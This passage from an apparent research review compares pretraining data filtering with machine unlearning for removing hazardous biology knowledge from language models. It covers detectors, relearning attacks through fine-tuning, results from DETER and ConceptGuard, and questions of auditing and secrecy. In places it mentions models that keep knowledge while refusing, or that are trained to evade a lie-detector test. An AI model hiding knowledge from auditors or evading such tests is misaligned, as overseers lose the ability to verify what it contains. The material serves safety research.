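On a test set that included ordinary web documents, the keyword list from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the relevant documents, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure the list's accuracy on the training data because labelling enough of it would have been too difficult.

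Documents the filter misses can leave a model with isolated pieces of knowledge. It might know one fact from a news story that used few technical terms, but nothing about the research behind it. When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of their classifier's labels, even a slightly higher error rate made filtering much less effective. In the Spanish experiment, a filtered model's Spanish improved quickly once a few stories got through. These isolated pieces of knowledge look much like what incomplete unlearning leaves behind, so finding one does not show whether the developer used filtering or unlearning.

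Harmless documents that the filter removed leave the opposite mark, which is missing knowledge. The weak filter discarded a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament that COVID-19 cut short in 2020, a report on oil prices during the Omicron wave and a discussion of how to make software harder to reverse-engineer. A filtered model might therefore know unusually little about sport and business in the pandemic years. No one seems to have tested this, but the questions would be easy to write. Such gaps would be a fairly telling trace of the filter, because nobody trying to exclude hazardous biology would leave out a basketball tournament on purpose.

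### What each observer could find

The table sets out what each of the observers described earlier could expect to find if the filter worked well and the unlearning was of a common kind, such as NPO, RMU or circuit breaking:

| The observer has | In a filtered model | In an unlearned model |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model's answers | Ignorance of one subject, perhaps with poor writing | The same, and sometimes a failure to use a supplied passage |
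| The unfiltered or original model too | Different answers on the subject and small differences everywhere | Larger differences near the removed content |
| Other developers' models | An unusual gap for a model of its ability | The same gap, sometimes with strangely low probabilities |
| A never-trained twin | Only the usual variation between training runs | True answers that are far too improbable |
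| The weights, and the means to fine-tune | Slow learning of the subject | Fast recovery, sometimes even from unrelated text |

An observer who has a model's weights from before and after unlearning can also subtract one set from the other to see where the developer intervened. RMU, for instance, adjusts only three layers. A filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart come from separate training runs, so they differ in every layer, and subtracting their weights reveals nothing about the missing subject.

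A model's activations may show whether it lacks knowledge or suppresses it, even without a second model for comparison. Rathi and Radford found that a simple classifier could identify medical tokens from a filtered model's activations almost as well as from an unfiltered model's. But it had difficulty distinguishing neurology from infectious disease using the filtered model's activations, perhaps because that model represented all of medicine as simply unfamiliar. The activations of an unlearned model that still contained the knowledge might distinguish such subjects.

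*The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich et al., 2026) compares a model's activations on a question that names a subject with its activations on the same question without the name. In ten models, these differences pointed in similar directions for questions about Harry Potter and in scattered directions for questions about the fictional writers in TOFU. The two sets of questions also differ in style and in how famous their subjects are, so the models' ignorance of the TOFU writers may not account for all of the scatter. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) compares activations across possible answers to test whether a model recognises the right one. This should distinguish hidden knowledge from absent knowledge, unless the developer has trained the model to evade the test.

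Peleg and colleagues used invented authors because they considered it too expensive to train a model without the content. For biology, O'Brien and colleagues have already released such a model.

### A test that the released models would allow

No published study appears to have run the same detector on filtered, unlearned and unfiltered language models. The detector study of RMU and NPO compared unlearned models only with their originals. *Compared to What?* comes closest, but its never-taught models lack a set of facts about people rather than a subject filtered out of pretraining. The relearning experiments with RMU cover all three kinds of model but measure how fast the loss falls, which a chatbot user cannot measure.

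The 2026 conference version of *Deep Ignorance* offers the released models as a testbed for unlearning research and notes how little is known about what distinguishes deep from shallow ignorance inside a model. Four of them form a ready-made experiment:

| | Without circuit breaking | With circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered data | Has the knowledge, no edit | Hides the knowledge, edited |
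| Filtered data | Lacks the knowledge, no edit | Lacks the knowledge, edited |

An experimenter could train a detector on the top row to distinguish the circuit-broken model from the unfiltered one, then apply it to the bottom row. If it flagged only the edited model there, it would be detecting the edit. If it flagged both models, it would be detecting missing knowledge, and its success on the top row would be little evidence that unlearning leaves a trace. A second detector could compare unlearned models with filtered ones directly, which is the comparison used to define unlearning. The experimenter should also apply RMU and NPO to the unfiltered model, because circuit breaking is only one method.

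The prompts should cover hazardous biology, ordinary biology and unrelated subjects, and some prompts should include a passage. These models have had no chat training, so the experimenter would have them continue a text or follow a few worked examples.

The main obstacle is that every released model comes from a single training run. A filtered model shares no training history with the unfiltered one, so a detector might distinguish them more easily than it distinguishes an unlearned model from its original, for reasons unrelated to biology. The weakly filtered model scored almost seven points higher than the strongly filtered one on LAMBADA, which doesn't test biology, and the gap may reflect this problem. Without repeated runs, nobody can tell how much of it is due to chance.

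A full run takes about 15,600 hours on an H100 chip, so five new models of each kind would need more than 150,000 hours. A first experiment could use less compute by starting from the filtered and unfiltered models that O'Brien and colleagues released from the end of the first 500 billion tokens. Repeating only the annealing stage with new random seeds would take about 1,400 hours per model. Models that start from the same checkpoint vary less than independently trained ones, so this experiment would understate the normal variation and make detection look easier than it is.

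The forget sets would not match exactly either. Circuit breaking targeted hazardous biology, while the strong filter also removed pandemic news and much else. O'Brien and colleagues have withheld the removed documents as a precaution, but they did release a model trained with a much narrower filter, which removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents. If that model has little enough hazardous knowledge, it would be the fairest stand-in for a model trained on everything except the hazardous material.

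## Whether indistinguishability is the right goal for hazardous knowledge

A person who asks a developer to delete their data wants a model that never learned it, but a developer who removes knowledge about weapons wants fewer people to be able to build them. Matching a model that never learned about weapons achieves the developer's goal only if that model is safe enough, and the developer may be able to make a safer one.

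### What the never-trained model offers

A model never trained on the hazardous content gives the developer a fixed target for test scores, writing style, knowledge of neighbouring subjects and relearning speed. If the unlearned model matches it down to the weights, no hidden knowledge of that content remains. An attacker who cannot tell that anything is missing also gets no hint about where to look.

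Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, give some evidence that this target is a good one. They paired 2,583 harmful texts with harmless texts about the same concepts, such as cybersecurity and social engineering. They fine-tuned chat models on both halves, then applied four unlearning methods to the harmful half. For comparison, they fine-tuned one model on the harmless half alone and another on the harmless half plus refusals of the harmful requests. A language model graded the answers to harmful requests for harmfulness and the answers to harmless requests for helpfulness. These are the scores for Llama-3.1-8B:

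| | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Trained on both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Trained on both, then RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Harmless half plus refusals | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Harmless half only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

RMU was the best of the four unlearning methods on this model, and it achieved half the difference achieved by the model that never saw the harmful texts. The ranking was the same on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model.

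Ignorance probably explains little of the never-trained model's low harmfulness, though. Llama scored 0.08 before this fine-tuning, presumably because its developer had already trained it to refuse such requests. Kale and Harris also left out inherently malicious subjects such as bioterrorism. Their result shows that leaving harmful texts out of fine-tuning works better than removing their effects afterwards, but it is weaker evidence about dangerous knowledge from pretraining.

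### A policy is not a list of documents

A developer needs a forget set to define a never-trained model, and a safety policy does not specify one. Yoon and colleagues give the example of making a model forget how to build bombs. Someone has to decide whether the forget set covers only step-by-step instructions or also a lot of chemistry.

Yoon and colleagues see a deeper problem than the vague boundary, which is that a safety policy concerns what a model should do, whatever data it learned from. Suppose a permitted textbook contains the same dangerous fact as the removed papers. A model never trained on those papers would still state the fact, so an unlearned model that matched it would have to state it too, and the policy would forbid both answers. They therefore describe WMDP as a test of capability suppression rather than unlearning.

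A developer can answer part of this objection by filtering the pretraining data and recording what the filter removes. The never-trained model is then well defined, and O'Brien and colleagues have trained several. But their filters varied widely in breadth, and each one produces a different reference model. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes the same difficulty with removing Spiderman. A list of copyrighted images would miss photographs of people in Spiderman costumes, while a list broad enough to prevent any likeness might include comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue.

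The developer has to choose between such filters by testing what the filtered models can do. Those tests show whether a filtered model is safe, and indistinguishability only extends that result to the unlearned model. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) expect developers to need several rounds to specify what a model should forget, because they will keep discovering new ways for a harmful capability to appear. Every revision changes the reference model, and if the content was learned in pretraining, producing the new reference takes another training run.

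A model that closely matches the reference would also share its weaknesses. Barez and colleagues warn that a model without detailed knowledge of security vulnerabilities may fail to recognise and avoid similar flaws in new settings. Yoon and colleagues accept such losses in their example of the unauthorised mathematical solutions, which is fair when a developer had no right to use the data. A developer concerned only with safety would rather keep the defensive skill, even though this makes the model easier to distinguish from the reference.

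### Knowledge a model can infer or look up

A model that never trained on dangerous texts can still be dangerous. Bogen and colleagues point out that a high-school chemistry curriculum contains enough information to derive formulas for toxic molecules, and that removing all of it would be far too broad. They illustrate the problem with CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data include no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, yet it can draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because people's own photographs, such as those taken at Disney World, show the character.

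Barez and colleagues distinguish knowledge, which can be a single fact, from capability, which combines many facts and skills. A model might reconstruct security exploits from basic programming concepts even after a developer had removed every text about exploits. They argue this from how models generalise and do not measure how often it happens. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtered models with 7 billion weights scored near chance, which suggests that a model of that size infers little of the missing biology. A more capable model could infer more, so a filter that makes a small model safe may not be enough for a large one.

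A model trained on filtered data can also use the missing information when a user supplies it in the prompt, and many systems can now search the web for it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) suggests that the model's ignorance may still help. Human experts are better than non-experts at finding answers in their own field, so a model that lacks knowledge of biology may be worse at finding and combining dangerous papers. Its authors knew of no direct test of this in large models.

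Sometimes the user already has the dangerous information. Bogen and colleagues imagine someone with a recipe for a toxic molecule who asks a model to explain the steps they do not understand. The model might provide a single detail about one reaction, and that detail would be harmless on its own. Any forget set that prevented this would also remove ordinary chemistry.

Yoon and colleagues answer a related objection by arguing that unlearning promises only to remove the influence of particular data, so a correctly unlearned model should still give any answer that the remaining data support. This defends the definition, but it also implies that meeting the definition does not make a model safe. Removing the knowledge does make misuse harder, because an attacker has to find the material, supply it and check what the model does with it. That may be enough to stop a beginner, though it may barely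 slow an expert.

### Harder to teach than a never-trained model

Resistance to relearning is one of the main advantages of a model never trained on the content over one that has unlearned it. Methods such as UNDO are designed to approach that level of resistance. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) shows that a developer can exceed it.

They pretrained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion weights on educational web text, using medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. The method has three parts:

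1. A classifier ranks all documents by medical content, and the developer removes the highest-ranked ones until they account for 20% of the text.
2. The model trains normally on what remains.
3. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model takes one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents, which make up 5% of the original text. These steps use a learning rate three to five times the ordinary one.

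The extra steps add about 2% to the training computation. Gradient ascent often ruins a finished model, but here the ordinary training between the steps keeps restoring general ability.

To measure resistance, Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned each model on medical papers from the PubMed database. They counted the tokens it needed before it predicted unseen papers as well as a model pretrained on unfiltered data, using the learning rate that was best for the attacker. The table gives the results for the largest models. The middle columns show the loss on correct answers before the attack, relative to the unfiltered model, so a higher number means that the model finds those answers less probable:

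| | Biology answers | Medical answers | Tokens needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Filtering documents | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Filtering tokens | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Filtering documents, with gradient ascent | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 million |

With gradient ascent during pretraining, the attacker needed about 20 times as much text as after filtering alone. The advantage grew with model size, from 3 times at 113 million weights to 4 times at 224 million and 13.5 times at 521 million. It nearly disappeared when Glarou and Jaggi instead applied gradient ascent, using the same documents, to a finished, filtered model with 521 million weights. The attacker then needed only 1.06 times as much text as after filtering alone.

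The damage to neighbouring knowledge was moderate. Biology loss rose from 0.44 to 0.59 above the unfiltered model's, so the typical probability of each token in a correct biology answer was about 14% lower than after filtering alone. Loss on questions from other subjects rose by a similar amount, from 0.03 to 0.16 above the unfiltered model's. RMU and token filtering did more damage to biology.

The damage also depended on how the training software kept its running statistics of past gradients. The main experiments kept separate statistics for the ordinary and the gradient-ascent steps. When both kinds of step shared one set, the damage to biology was many times greater. The model also began with a much higher loss on medical papers, but nearly all of the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of the attack, so poor performance before an attack is a bad guide to how well a model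 will resist one.

The factor of 20 is easy to misread, because predicting medical papers is not the same as knowing medicine. When the filtered model with 521 million weights caught up with the unfiltered one on PubMed text, its loss on medical answers was 1.54 above the unfiltered model's, up from 1.37 before the attack. It had apparently learned how medical papers read without improving at medical questions. A longer attack gives better evidence of resistance. After fine-tuning on about 16 million tokens, the largest model trained with gradient ascent was still worse at medical questions than the filtered one, though by then it was about level with the token-filtered model.

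All of these budgets are also small. In this attack, 2.09 million tokens is about 50 training steps, or 0.01% of the model's pretraining text. Glarou and Jaggi trained each model only once and did not test truly hazardous knowledge. Every method eventually lost its advantage on PubMed text. Their experiment shows that a model can be harder to teach than one that never saw the data, but it does not show that the added difficulty can be enough to stop a serious attacker.

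Resistance of this kind conflicts with indistinguishability. Before the attack, the largest model trained with gradient ascent had a loss on PubMed text 7.8 nats per token higher than the filtered model's, so it made a typical token in a medical paper about 2,500 times less probable. Anyone who could read its token probabilities would recognise it within a few words. Glarou and Jaggi also trained a model with 113 million weights to imitate an early checkpoint of itself, which served as the ignorant model. The attacker then needed 1.4 times as much text as after filtering alone, compared with 1.8 to 2.0 times after gradient ascent that reduced general ability by a similar amount.

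A model that resists being taught a subject would hinder honest users as well as attackers. That would be a serious defect in medicine, where a hospital might want to fine-tune the model on medical records, but few people have a legitimate reason to teach a public model how to make a pathogen more dangerous. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) explicitly aims for such resistance, so that new data cannot teach the model a forbidden capability but the model stays useful for ordinary work.

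### Secrecy, users and auditors

Unlearning that nobody can detect may mislead the model's users. A model that never learned the content often invents answers, so an unlearned model that matched it would do the same. Gu and colleagues argue that inventing an answer misleads users more than openly admitting uncertainty.

Yoon and colleagues expect a model that lacks information to invent answers, and they treat a rule about when to abstain as a separate choice. A developer could therefore give the reference model, which never saw the hazardous content, the usual training in admitting ignorance, and then make the unlearned model match it. Users would get an honest "I don't know" but would not learn that the developer had removed the subject on purpose. A biosecurity researcher would want to know that before relying on the model, and a sentence in the model's documentation would be enough to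 disclose it.

Open refusal also has a weakness, because an auditor who sees a refusal learns the model's policy but very little about what its weights contain. The ReVa experiments showed that a model can decline to answer while it still has the knowledge.

Auditors do not need a visible trace either, because it shows only that somebody edited the model, and a failed edit can leave one too. Weights alone cannot prove which data a developer used, so to confirm a removal, an auditor needs the original model, a record of the procedure and permission to attack the edited model by fine-tuning it. Barez and colleagues list audits with different levels of access among the essential parts of unlearning. They also note that the law treats data as either deleted or not, whereas existing checks give only probabilities.

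The better argument against secrecy concerns unannounced removals. Kale and Harris warn that someone could use unlearning to suppress true or beneficial information. A developer with a perfect method could delete reports of its own misconduct from a model, and journalists who questioned the model couldn't tell it apart from one that had never been trained on them. Traces give outsiders some chance of discovering the deletion.

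The value of secrecy depends on what the developer has already disclosed. If a company announces that it has removed knowledge of dangerous pathogens, an attacker can learn the subject without a detector. Indistinguishability could then hide only the details, such as which laboratory techniques the company considered most dangerous. Those details can matter if the forget set includes unpublished findings, but a developer can also obscure them by removing knowledge of a wider area. When the removed content concerns a private person, keeping the subject secret matters too, because announcing the removal would draw attention to the person's name.

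A filter has to recognise the outputs it blocks, which creates another secrecy problem. Bogen and colleagues recall that Facebook once asked people to upload intimate images of themselves so that it could find and remove copies. A company can keep such a filter confidential on its own servers, but if it released the filter with an open-weight model, anyone could study the filter to find out what the company wanted to hide.

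### Which goal suits which threat

For hazardous knowledge, a developer can state the safety goal without referring to a never-trained model:

$$\max_{a \in A(B)} C\big(a(\theta)\big) \le \tau$$

Here $\theta$ is the released model, $A(B)$ is the set of attacks available to an adversary with budget $B$, $C$ measures the resulting dangerous capability, and $\tau$ is the highest acceptable level. A model never trained on the hazardous content fails this test if it can infer too much of that content from the remaining data, and a model that is easy to distinguish from it may pass.

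The formula is useful only if $C$ is a good measure. Bogen and colleagues criticise multiple-choice tests such as WMDP for leaving out open-ended reasoning about material the user supplies. They also stress that the danger depends on the user. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version they quote, counted a model as high risk if, among other things, its help would enable anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. To test for that, an experimenter has to compare what people can achieve with the model, including its search tools, to what they can achieve without it.

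The set of attacks depends on whether the developer keeps the weights:

| Threat | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary user relies on an invented answer | Honest refusal | Honest refusal |
| A user tries jailbreaks or supplies dangerous papers | Capability below a threshold, tested with filters and monitoring in place | Capability below a threshold, tested without them |
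| An attacker fine-tunes the model | Screening of fine-tuning data, plus a capability test afterwards | Resistance to relearning, plus a capability test afterwards |
| An observer looks for a private deletion | Indistinguishable answers | Indistinguishable answers and weights |

The developer of a closed model can combine imperfect defences, change them later and decide who gets access. Barez and colleagues note that cybersecurity professionals need detailed information about vulnerabilities that would be dangerous in other hands. A developer could give vetted professionals the original model and everyone else an unlearned one, as long as the unlearned version stays below the threshold. Making that version look as if it had never had the knowledge would add little protection. But if someone stole the weights, the developer would face the same threats as if it had published them.

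With an open-weight model, the developer loses these controls at release. Bogen and colleagues point out that such a model cannot implement system-level guardrails by itself, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* adds that users can disable refusals and monitoring. Honest refusal still helps people who want reliable answers, but it does not stop an attacker. Resistance to relearning matters much more here, and the evidence favours building it in during pretraining. This resistance does not help against an attacker who connects the model to a search engine without changing its weights, and no safeguard yet withstands search access combined with fine-tuning.

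A never-trained model is still useful in these tests as the baseline for relearning speed. A model that is harder to teach than that baseline, as in *DETER*, is distinguishable from it, but a developer concerned only with misuse has no reason to remove the difference.
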